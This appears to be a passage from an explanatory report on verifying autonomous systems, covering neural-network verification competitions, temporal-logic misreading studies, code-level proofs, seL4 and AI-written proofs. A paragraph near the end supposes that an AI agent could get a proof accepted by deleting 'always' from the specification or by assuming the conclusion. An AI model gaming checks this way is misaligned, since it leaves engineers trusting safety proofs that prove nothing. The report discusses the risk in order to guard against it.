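Every year, VNN-COMP compares verification tools on the same networks and properties. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 16 main sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on six of the sets:

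| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images (vision transformer) | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
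| Classifying images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for the largest network, VGG16, but left many open for a vision transformer about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the input set, and some of the VGG16 problems change only a few pixels. The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for driverless cars. No tool proved any property, and the winner found small changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 cases.

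The tools have become much better at handling small networks. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. Researchers built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall.

Verification tools have bugs too. The competition's organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN in the main sets, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a tool with a late programming error. Other mistakes may go unnoticed, because a claimed proof counts unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the competition has no way to confirm them. Ladner and colleagues therefore want tools eventually to produce proofs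 that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another problem, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. In an additional set of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property therefore has both a proof and a counterexample, probably because the organisers do not penalise a counterexample that fails by 0.0001 or less.

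### Verify the network, the loop or a filter

Suppose the braking car uses one neural network to estimate the gap from camera images and another to choose its acceleration. Engineers could try to verify each network directly. This works best for the acceleration network, which may have only a few inputs. For the camera network, they could prove that small changes to particular photographs change its estimate only slightly, but not that the estimate is correct on the road.

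Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, classified 83.5% of the unchanged test images correctly. A tool could prove that it classified 66.0% of the test images correctly under all allowed changes. For a network of the same design trained with a tolerance of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

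The engineers could instead verify the closed loop (the controller and the car's motion together), assuming a limit on the perception error. If the car in the earlier example never overestimates the gap by more than 2 metres, it can stay safe by starting to brake at an estimated 31.1 metres instead of 29.1. Mitsch and colleagues proved the corresponding result for robots whose position is uncertain. This approach needs no formula for what a pedestrian looks like. But if the camera network misses a pedestrian, the error has no useful limit and the theorem does not apply.

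A proof about the loop can also include a learned controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for tools that verify such systems. VNN-COMP also includes a few of these problems, with small networks. In one set, tools check whether a system that starts in a safe region always stays there. The set has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the best tools proved six safe and found counterexamples for the other six. Another set models a drone, with a second neural network approximating the drone's physics. Its 68 proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

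The remaining option is to put a small verified filter between the acceleration network and the car:

```
if gap > D(v):   use the network's command
otherwise:       brake
```

The braking proof depends only on the check before each command and the limits on acceleration, not on the reason for the command, so it covers any network, however large or badly trained. Mitsch and colleagues make the same point about other control algorithms, as long as software checks their decisions while the robot runs. Ishii cites one team that tested such a filter in a racing simulator and another that built a safeguard for a neural network driving a car.

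For learned controllers, a filter seems the best choice where engineers can write down a simple safety condition, because the proof does not get harder as the network grows. The filter may brake so often that the car becomes useless, so engineers need separate evidence that the car can still do its job. The filter also needs a reliable measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from the camera network, the filter will also miss any pedestrian the network misses. Engineers can add a separate sensor such as radar, but they still have to assume something about its errors.

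These approaches can be combined. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle for which engineers verified both the networks that interpret sonar images and parts of the closed loop.

### When the dynamics are unknown

All the proofs about motion so far need equations for how the system moves. Accurate equations may not be available for an underwater vehicle in a current. Engineers can estimate equations from recorded data and then verify those, but the difference between the estimate and the real system is hard to measure. Samari and colleagues mainly survey methods that derive a guarantee directly from data.

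Many of these methods involve finding a barrier certificate, a function that is negative in every starting state, is zero or more in every unsafe state, and never increases during a run. No run can therefore get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For a braking car, *v*²/2*b* − gap is such a function. Without equations, engineers can check the third condition only at the states they have recorded, and they need a further assumption to cover the others. Samari and colleagues sort the resulting guarantees into three groups, which stopping distances can illustrate.

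Structural guarantees rely on a known pattern in the system's behaviour. If a car's stopping distance never gets shorter as its speed rises, one accurate measurement at 20 m/s gives an upper limit on its stopping distance at every lower speed. The guarantee has no exceptions as long as the pattern holds and the road and brakes stay the same.

Lipschitz guarantees rely on a limit to how fast a system's behaviour can change between nearby states. Suppose engineers measure a vehicle's stopping distance at every whole number of metres per second from 10 to 20, and know that it changes by at most 4 metres for each 1 m/s. At any speed in between, the stopping distance is then at most 2 metres longer than at the nearest measured speed. This takes 11 measurements for one variable, but testing every combination of 11 values for each of six variables would take about 1.8 million. The engineers also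 need a reason to believe the 4-metre limit. If they estimate it from the same data, the guarantee is no more certain than that estimate.

Statistical guarantees need less knowledge of the system but allow exceptions. If a car completes 4,603 independent test runs without a failure, engineers can conclude with 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. This assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions the car will meet in use, so tests on dry roads can't establish its failure rate on ice.

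## Checking that the model says what people meant

A proof compares a model with a formula, so it cannot reveal that the formula is wrong. Suppose an engineer writing the half-second collision requirement forgets the "always" operator, G:

```
Intended:   G ( course(1,2) → F≤0.5 alert(1,2) )
Written:        course(1,2) → F≤0.5 alert(1,2)
```

Without G, the formula applies only to the first moment of each run. If the drones start on the ground, they are not on a collision course at that moment, so the formula is true even if the software never displays an alert. A model checker would correctly report success. Checking whether the trigger ever occurs exposes some empty proofs, but not this one, because collision courses occur later in the run.

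Verification proves that every run of the model satisfies the formula, but people need every run to be one they would accept. The proof guarantees this if every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable, so the danger is a run that satisfies the formula but that people would not accept. A computer cannot find such runs unaided, because nobody has written down which runs are acceptable. A formula can also forbid acceptable runs, but this usually does less harm, since engineers tend to notice when the tool returns a harmless run as a counterexample.

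Engineers can look for unwanted runs by asking experts to read the specification, running the model in a simulator, studying counterexamples, and planting faults to see whether the checks detect them.

### How people misread formulas

Two researchers at Brown University watched a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic (LTL) at a research talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then spent two years studying how people misunderstand LTL. They collected likely misconceptions in a first round with 90 students, then used three more rounds to measure how often people made mistakes. The questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

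| Group | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the collision example. They had the most trouble reading formulas that used "until". About half of the 57 students missed that "*x* until *y*" requires *y* to happen eventually. Others assumed that *x* has to stop when *y* starts.

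Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, show why that second assumption is tempting. If a robot's motor is on until the robot reaches its destination, an English speaker expects the motor to stop there. But the formula "on U destination" also allows the motor to keep running, so a reviewer could approve it without noticing that the robot may drive past its destination. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reanalysed data from one LTL study and found that nearly half of the novices' mistakes and 80% of the experts' mistakes fit theories of how ordinary words carry unstated meaning. Training in logic may therefore do little to prevent many of the mistakes experts still make.

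People make fewer mistakes when judging a single run than when writing or describing a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, surveyed 24 people through a symposium for specialists in temporal logic. These experts made mistakes in 34% of the formulas they wrote, 20% of their descriptions of formulas, and 8% of their judgements about whether a particular run satisfied a formula. Many questions involved a variant of LTL for finite runs, which may have raised the error rates. Error rates among three groups of students followed the same order.

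### Reviewing rules for capture the flag

Someone who reviews a specification has to read each formula correctly and also decide whether every run that the formulas allow is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 people. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited members of formal methods research groups.

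The participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Next to the map was a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
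- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

Everyone first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned extra money for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would average 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would average 50%.

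The participants usually approved the specifications, both the valid ones and those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the notation above, they would have checked whether *P* contains something from *I*, rather than whether *P* contains anything outside *I*.

An approval of this kind is weak evidence that a specification is sound. Suppose, for example, that one specification in five is faulty, and a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 specifications, the reviewer approves 72 sound ones and 12 faulty ones. So 12 of the 84 approved specifications, or 14%, are faulty, compared with 20% before the review.

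Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically detectable but negligible. People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field best were very confident whether or not they were right.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. More complex specifications did not produce significantly worse results either, although all were short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, far less than any real system would need.

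The setting limits how far these figures apply to engineering. The game was artificial, nobody had experience of the task, and a wrong answer cost at most a small bonus. Even the formal methods experts had probably had little practice in checking specifications by hand. A drone operator reviewing rules about drones would know far more about what can go wrong. On the other hand, the game had a clear goal and opponents that stood still, which made the task easier than deciding whether a drone's behaviour is safe. Siu and colleagues do not apply their 45% to real robots, and others should not either. Their result still puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can validate a system by reading its formulas. The team found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

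The same researchers then tried to help reviewers by making them work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a sequel also called *STL*, recruited 55 people for a similar game in which they judged whether a specification was valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any path that broke the specification.

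| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but their scores cannot be compared directly with the earlier 45% because the first experiment offered three answer choices. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time, though only seven participants rated themselves as highly familiar.

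Drawing three winning paths was a flawed way to validate a specification, because they prove very little about all the other paths. A single losing path is enough to prove the specification invalid, and the drawing may have kept people's attention on the runs that work. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is close to what a model checker does when it searches for a violation. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or recruiting people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

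### Running the model in a simulated world

Experts who cannot read a formula may still recognise bad behaviour. The Naval Research Laboratory's tools therefore include a simulator that runs models written as SCR tables, the laboratory's tabular format. A user changes the inputs with buttons, switches and dials and watches the outputs. The simulator logs every change of state and warns the user if a run violates a property or an assumption. But it works in discrete steps and has no three-dimensional display, so users cannot watch a vehicle drive.

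Heitmeyer and Leonard joined it to eBotworks, a three-dimensional simulator for unmanned ground vehicles. They built a virtual world with roads, packages and other vehicles, and divided the work between the two programs:

1. The user gives a command in the SCR simulator, which acts as the vehicle's controller.
2. The SCR simulator passes the command to eBotworks through shared files.
3. eBotworks plans a path, moves the vehicle and displays the result.
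4. eBotworks sends the vehicle's status and location back, and the SCR simulator checks the properties again.

This set-up exposed the error described earlier, in which the bomb-disposal vehicle came home without first unloading the explosive ordnance. A formula for the property that the vehicle violated could be:

```
G ( at_home → not carrying_ordnance )
```

The check was verification, while deciding that a vehicle should never bring explosives home was validation. The display also gives viewers a chance to catch mistakes that no property covers. Even if nobody had written down the property about explosives, a bomb-disposal technician watching the screen would probably have objected.

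This is one error in one demonstration, so it shows that the method can work but not how many errors it would miss. A simulation covers only the scenarios that somebody tries. It also relies on a second model, the virtual world, which may have errors of its own. The unmanned aircraft described earlier, for example, came closer together in a detailed flight simulator than in the model used for the proof.

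### Explaining counterexamples

When a model checker returns a counterexample, someone has to work out what it means. If the run it shows is unacceptable, the design is wrong. If the run is harmless, the formula is too strict. If the run could never happen, the model probably lacks an assumption. An engineer who cannot follow the counterexample cannot tell these cases apart, and may change a correct design to satisfy a bad formula.

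In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at the engineering company Bosch. Most thought formal verification could make systems safer but found the notation and results hard to understand. One safety engineer said of LTL formulas that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

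The team then tested a tool that explains counterexamples. A model checker's raw output is a long formula and a list of states with the values of many variables. The tool names the conflicting requirements in structured English, identifies the components they belong to, and marks the state where the run goes wrong. In the test case, it showed that one channel of a power steering system was passive in the third state when it should have been in control.

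Thirteen engineers with some background in formal methods first worked with raw output for an airbag system, and then with an explained counterexample for the power steering:

| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
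| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

There was no control group, and everyone saw the explained version second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But the power steering was the harder system, with seven engineers calling it difficult, compared with two for the airbag. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output, which should have made it easier to read. The explanations therefore probably helped.

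The experiment measured whether engineers could find a conflict between the requirements for a whole system and those for its parts. Engineers might find such a conflict and still miss that the requirements as a whole describe the wrong system. Only four of the 13 expected to use the tool in their own projects, mainly because it did not fit their existing processes and software.

### Asking about runs instead of formulas

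A successful proof produces no counterexample, so reviewers need other informative runs to study. Hurley and colleagues propose showing them runs that barely satisfy the specification. Signal temporal logic makes this possible by measuring the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. If a robot has to stay at least 1.5 metres from an obstacle, reviewers could watch it pass at 1.51 metres and judge whether that looks safe.

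Prasad and colleagues instead use runs on which two candidate formulas disagree. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of runs that the two formulas allow. The tool takes examples from these sets:

```
A ∩ (not B)     runs that only the first formula allows
B ∩ (not A)     runs that only the second formula allows
```

For the robot's motor, one candidate formula might be "on U destination" and the other "on U (destination and not on)". The tool shows the user a run in which the motor is still on when the robot arrives, and the user says whether this is acceptable. If it isn't, the tool can discard the first formula, and the user doesn't have to read either one.

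The candidates can come from a language model, and the tool adds variants that contain common misconceptions. Prasad and colleagues tried the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. They had to classify a median of 13 runs for a question with nine candidates and eight runs for one with three. This is modest work for a single important requirement, but a specification with 117 requirements, like the dressing robot's, would need perhaps a thousand judgements or more.

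If the answers rule out every candidate, the tool reports a problem instead of choosing the least bad formula. But it cannot detect a mistake that all the candidates share, because it asks only about runs on which they differ. A larger pool of candidates makes such a mistake less likely. The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) can search among millions of formulas, and users can also answer questions in plain language.

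### Planting faults

Engineers can also test the validation process by introducing a fault on purpose. For the drones, they could delete the rule that displays the collision alert and run the proof again. The intended formula would fail, but the version without G would still succeed, showing that it never tested the alert.

They could also plant faults in the formulas and count how many the reviewers catch. Random changes, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", often produce formulas that nobody would write. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Prasad and colleagues instead turn each known misconception into a rule for rewriting a correct formula, for instance by removing an "always". Their teaching software uses the resulting formulas as wrong answers, but they would also make a realistic test for reviewers.

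Reviewers who catch only four of ten planted faults are probably missing many real faults of the same kind. If they catch all ten, their approval is more reliable, although they may still miss kinds of fault that nobody planted. Telling reviewers that some formulas are wrong might also make them less inclined to approve everything. Another remedy for that bias, which Siu and colleagues suggest, is to present several specifications and ask which one is valid.

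### What to ask for as evidence

A signature under a list of formulas is weak evidence of validation, and so is an expert's confidence. A reviewer who receives a proof about the collision alert should ask for records that someone else can check:

- **The people who judged the behaviour, and their experience.** At least one should have controlled drones, since a logician cannot tell whether a single beep would get a busy operator's attention.
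- **The runs they judged, with their verdicts.** These should include runs that barely satisfy the formula, runs that barely violate it, and runs in which a collision course begins well after take-off.
- **The results of planted faults.** The proof should fail when engineers remove the alert, and the record should give the share of altered formulas that the reviewers caught.
- **The simulation logs.** They should list the scenarios, the properties checked, and any objections from people who watched.
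- **The mistakes found and the changes made.** Formal modelling exposed errors in the requirements for the space station, the A-7 aircraft and the flight guidance system, so an empty list suggests that nobody looked very hard.
- **The exact formula that people validated.** It has to be the one that the tool proved, because removing a single G can make the proof worthless.

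## From the verified model to the program

A verified model of the drone software might contain a single rule that raises an alert for every pair of drones on a collision course. A programmer could write that rule in C as a loop over all the pairs:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (j = i + 1; j < n - 1; j++)
        if (course(i, j)) alert(i, j);
```

The condition in the second line should be `j < n`. C numbers the drones from 0, so the program never compares any drone with the last one on the list. In a fleet of ten, it checks only 36 of the 45 pairs. The proof about the model is still correct, but two drones can collide without an alert.

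The program has runs that the model does not allow, so *S* ⊆ *M* in the seven-step argument is false. Engineers can address this by generating the code from the model, proving that the code matches the model, generating tests from the model, or verifying the code directly.

### Generating the code

A code generator reads the model and writes the program by fixed rules, so no programmer gets the chance to mistype a loop. The Naval Research Laboratory's SCR tools include one. For the coolant controller, the table row that changes the mode from Permitted to TooLow could become:

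```
if (mode == PERMITTED && old_pressure >= LOW && pressure < LOW)
    mode = TOO_LOW;
```

The generator must be correct, because a fault in it could cause faults in every program it produces. The program also needs code that the model leaves out, such as the code that reads the pressure sensor. This code is usually handwritten, and it can make the program behave differently from the model. For example, if the sensor code takes one reading per second and the pressure dips below Low for half a second, the model changes mode but the program may not.

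*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use, several of which rely on generated code. The developers of HACL*, a cryptographic library, wrote it in a language designed for proof and used a tool to translate it into C. The survey lists it at 31,000 lines and less than one person-year of effort. According to *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), libraries like it protect communications in Firefox, Chrome and Android.

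Automatic code generation is poorly suited to some software. Zhao et al. (2017) wrote in the survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* that they knew of no research on automatically generating a separation kernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps different programs' data apart. Separation kernels have to be very efficient and usually include assembly language.

### Proving that the code matches the model

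If a program already exists, or needs hand-tuning, engineers can prove that the model allows everything the program does. They first define when a program state *c* matches a model state *m*, and then prove two statements:

```
Start:  every initial c matches some initial m
Step:   if c matches m and the program can go from c to c′,
        then the model can go from m to some m′ that matches c′
```

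By induction, every run of the program then follows some run of the model. The second statement is false for the faulty loop because, when the last two drones are on a collision course, the program finishes its pass without an alert, and the model has no matching step.

The program usually needs many small steps to do what the model does in one, so engineers let the model stay in the same state while the program takes them. But this also lets a program that hangs match a model that never changes state. To carry over a service property, engineers also have to prove that the program always finishes these steps. For the half-second alert, they also need an upper limit on how long the steps take on the actual processor.

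### Generating tests from the model

A complete proof about the code may cost too much. In 2002 Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler, of NASA and the US standards institute NIST, discussed automatic test generation as a cost-effective way to use formal techniques without full verification.

A model checker can produce a test from a false claim. Suppose an engineer enters the claim that the coolant controller never goes from Permitted to High. The tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of pressures that causes this change. The engineer feeds the same pressures to the real program and compares its mode with the model's. Four claims like this, one for each row of the table, give four tests that together exercise every rule.

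Unlike a proof about source code, these tests run the compiled program, and can run it on its actual processor, so they may also expose faults in the compiler or the hardware. But they can miss faults in cases they don't cover. A test of the drone software that puts one pair of drones on a collision course finds the faulty loop only if the pair includes the last drone, as nine of the 45 pairs do.

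Very abstract models are also poor sources of tests. Beckert, Bruns and Grebing describe this problem in *Mind the Gap* for the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. The standard requires considerable testing, but it does not require developers to relate the tests formally to the security model.

### Verifying the code directly

Engineers can also skip the separate model and attach the property to the program as an annotation. For the loop, it could be:

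```
after every pass:   for all i < j < n,   course(i, j) → alerted(i, j)
```

A verification tool would fail to prove this for the faulty loop. To prove it for the corrected one, the tool would typically need further annotations describing each loop's progress, such as "the program has checked every pair whose first drone comes before *i*". Selvaraj's team had trouble with this kind of annotation when they applied SPARK to the lane-change module.

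Source-code proof can save money despite the work it takes. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot et al.) reports that two aircraft makers replaced some of their testing with formal verification and found it cost-effective. The savings came partly from easier maintenance. The companies had to repeat the same checks many times, so a first proof could be worthwhile even if it cost more than a round of tests.

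But a proof about the code alone covers less of the original problem. The program contains a list of drone positions and a display, but not the drones themselves. A proof can relate the list to the display, while the model relates both to aircraft that move and radio links that fail. Engineers will usually want a model of a system that acts in the physical world, even if they verify the code directly.

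### What engineers still have to trust

Each approach depends on a trusted computing base, the components that nobody has verified in the project. A fault in any of them can invalidate the result.

| Approach | What it can establish | What engineers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the code | The program follows the model's rules | The generator, hand-written parts, compiler, operating system and hardware |
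| Prove that the code matches the model | Every run of the program matches a run of the model | The proof checker, the formal definition of the programming language, the compiler, operating system and hardware |
| Generate tests | The program agrees with the model in the tested runs | The test equipment, and the program's behaviour in every other run |
| Verify the code directly | The source code has the stated properties | The verification tool, compiler, operating system and hardware |

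Engineers can shorten these lists by verifying more of the components. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the source code. Brun and colleagues report that verifying 42,000 lines of compiler took about 100,000 lines of proof, and that Airbus uses CompCert for aircraft control systems. Engineers can also prove properties of the machine code, which removes the compiler from the list but requires a formal model of the processor.

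A proof checker can be much smaller than the software that finds proofs, because it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. Its developers can even prove it correct, but that proof is weak evidence if the same checker verified it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes how researchers made the danger of self-justification minimal for one such checker, HOL, by translating the proof into other systems.

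Hardware can never come off the list entirely because alpha particles, for instance, sometimes change the contents of a computer's memory. Cofer (2015) notes in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* that certification generally requires developers to qualify any tools they use, so a new verification tool can add paperwork.

### The Navy's communications device

The Naval Research Laboratory's cryptographic device shows how much work engineers can save by choosing a narrow property to verify. The device's separation kernel had about 3,000 lines of code, and the property was that data in one compartment could neither leak into another nor influence it.

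In *Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System*, Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2008) started with a compact model that contained only the information needed to reason about separation. After proving the separation property for this model, they divided the code into three categories. Only the first category, which made up less than 10% of the code, needed formal verification, and the argument for the other two was relatively trivial.

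Zhao et al. list a specification of 368 lines and 11 weeks of work, which is very little for a proof that reaches the source code. But they give only a total for the time, without separating the specification, the proofs and the work on the code. The total also does not show how long the team needed to find out what the kernel was supposed to do, so it is a poor guide to how much work a project would take if it started without settled requirements.

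Heitmeyer and Leonard list the device's evaluation at EAL6+ of the Common Criteria, whose highest level is EAL7. In 2010, Beckert and colleagues pointed out that even the top levels did not require a formal proof that the code conforms to its specification. The laboratory's demonstration about the C code therefore went further than the standard required.

The same shortcut would work less well for the collision alert, which has a half-second deadline. Engineers can set aside most of the program when checking for data leaks, because code that cannot access another compartment's data cannot leak it. But any code that keeps the processor busy, even code unrelated to drones or collisions, can delay an alert past its deadline.

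### seL4 and an unmanned helicopter

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that separates programs and controls their access to memory and devices. Its developers proved much more about it than the Navy team proved about theirs. They showed that about 10,000 lines of C match a specification of everything the kernel does, and later added proofs of security properties. For some ARM processors, they also connected the C code to the machine code.

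The first of these proofs took about 200,000 lines and 25 person-years. About 12 person-years went into the kernel, and most of the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Huang and colleagues give a total of 31.2 person-years, which probably includes some of the later proofs. At 12 person-years per 10,000 lines, a million lines of driving software would take 1,200 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the length.

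The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the kernel's assembly code, its start-up code and the hardware were correct. The machine-code proof removed the assumption about the compiler but still assumed that the hardware was correct. More importantly for autonomy, neither proof covers the programs that run on the kernel, so a flight controller running on seL4 can still have bugs.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out what a verified kernel could do for real vehicles. One of them was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved its existing software onto the verified kernel seL4, divided the software into separate compartments, and rebuilt some of the critical parts. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, which suggests that a company can use a verified kernel without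 employing many verification experts.

HACMS also had professional attackers test the result. Even when they started with full control of one compartment, they could not break out of it. This is encouraging, but the test covers only the attacks they tried.

Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof. The proof covered the kernel and showed that it limited how far a fault could spread. On a drone, this could keep a hijacked camera program from switching off the collision alert, if the engineers had set up the compartments correctly. They would still need separate evidence that the alert program detects collision courses. Dividing the work this way seems realistic for autonomy software, because the separation proof doesn't grow as the software in the compartments becomes more complicated.

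### Where the errors were

Verified software can still contain errors. In a 2017 study, a University of Washington team examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once, whose developers had proved them correct. The team found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Most were in the code that connected the verified programs to the operating system and the network, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. The team found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified.

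CompCert's record is similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the errors found in the compiler, none of which was in the verified parts. Two were in the rules for reading C programs, and a few concerned the meaning of instructions for particular processors. Most were in the last stage, which expands the instructions and prints them as assembly language. Even so, CompCert had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

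This is good evidence that proof works where engineers apply it, and it also shows where they should test. For the drone software, they should concentrate on the boundaries, where a position report may arrive damaged, a display driver may ignore a command, or a computer may restart halfway through writing a file. Similarly, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, most of the errors it reviews are ordinary ones that systematic testing could find.

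The drone software would probably have proportionally more errors outside the proof than CompCert does. A compiler translates one text into another, and C has a published standard. The drone software has to deal with radios, sensors and an operator, and its developers have to write much of the specification themselves.

### Proofs written by AI

Most of the person-years in these projects went into writing proofs, and AI can now do much of that work. Engineers don't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by the same rules, whoever wrote it. An AI can therefore make thousands of mistakes and still arrive at a sound proof.

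Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026, dozens of agents running the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as the first seL4 proof, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave the agents occasional high-level instructions. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text in which language models write. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, less than many companies would spend on a verification specialist for a year.

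The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded with a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements and stored them separately from their proofs. Engineers could organise a software proof in the same way, with a statement for each component and agents working on many statements at once. Smaller projects need far fewer resources. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise another theorem, about sums of three primes, in three days.

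The agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem is imperfect evidence of how well they can verify programs, because they had a published human proof to follow and nobody has written one for a drone controller. Unlike the theorem, software also changes from week to week. But most steps in a proof about ordinary code require far less mathematical depth than number theory does. The main difficulty is the number of steps, and teams of agents handle large numbers of routine steps well. In 2025, Brun and colleagues thought that automatically engineering trusted software, from specification to proof, could become a reality within five to ten years. Automated proving now looks likely to arrive early in that period or before it.

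### Cheaper proofs and the specification

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as in Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof checker Lean. Zhao et al. list seL4's specification at 4,970 lines. Even if agents had written the whole seL4 proof overnight, people would still have had to decide whether those lines described the kernel they wanted. The capture-the-flag experiment suggests that making this judgment is hard even for a much shorter specification.

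When a proof fails, Huang and colleagues write, the engineer normally adjusts the program, the specification or the proof and tries again. Automating this routine adds a risk, because an AI agent with permission to change all three could get a proof accepted by weakening the specification, for example by deleting "always" from the collision requirement, or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. The Fermat project checked for the first problem by comparing its theorem statement with Mathlib's, and for the second by confirming that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Software projects need the same discipline, with a specification that people have approved and that the agents cannot edit.

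Letting one language model write the specification, the code and the proof from the same conversation would also be unwise without separate validation. If the model defined "collision course" as the drones already being within 50 metres of each other, all three could be consistent with one another and the alert would still come too late.

Proofs that take little effort can make validation easier, though. Engineers can plant more faults, try more versions of a requirement, and prove many small consequences that a drone operator can judge. For example, they could try to prove that the operator never gets an alert about a drone that is still in the hangar. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a concrete run that the operator can discuss.

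How much engineers still have to specify depends on the property. Brun and colleagues list expectations that apply to most programs, such as not crashing, hanging or reading memory that isn't theirs. Engineers hardly have to write anything new for these properties, so making proofs easier to produce should help almost immediately. If the drone loop ran one position too far, trying to prove memory safety could reveal that it reads past the end of the list. But the faulty loop stops one position too early, so it reads only valid memory and never crashes. A proof can rule out that mistake only if someone has specified that every pair of drones needs an alert.

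## Monitoring in operation and verifying again after changes

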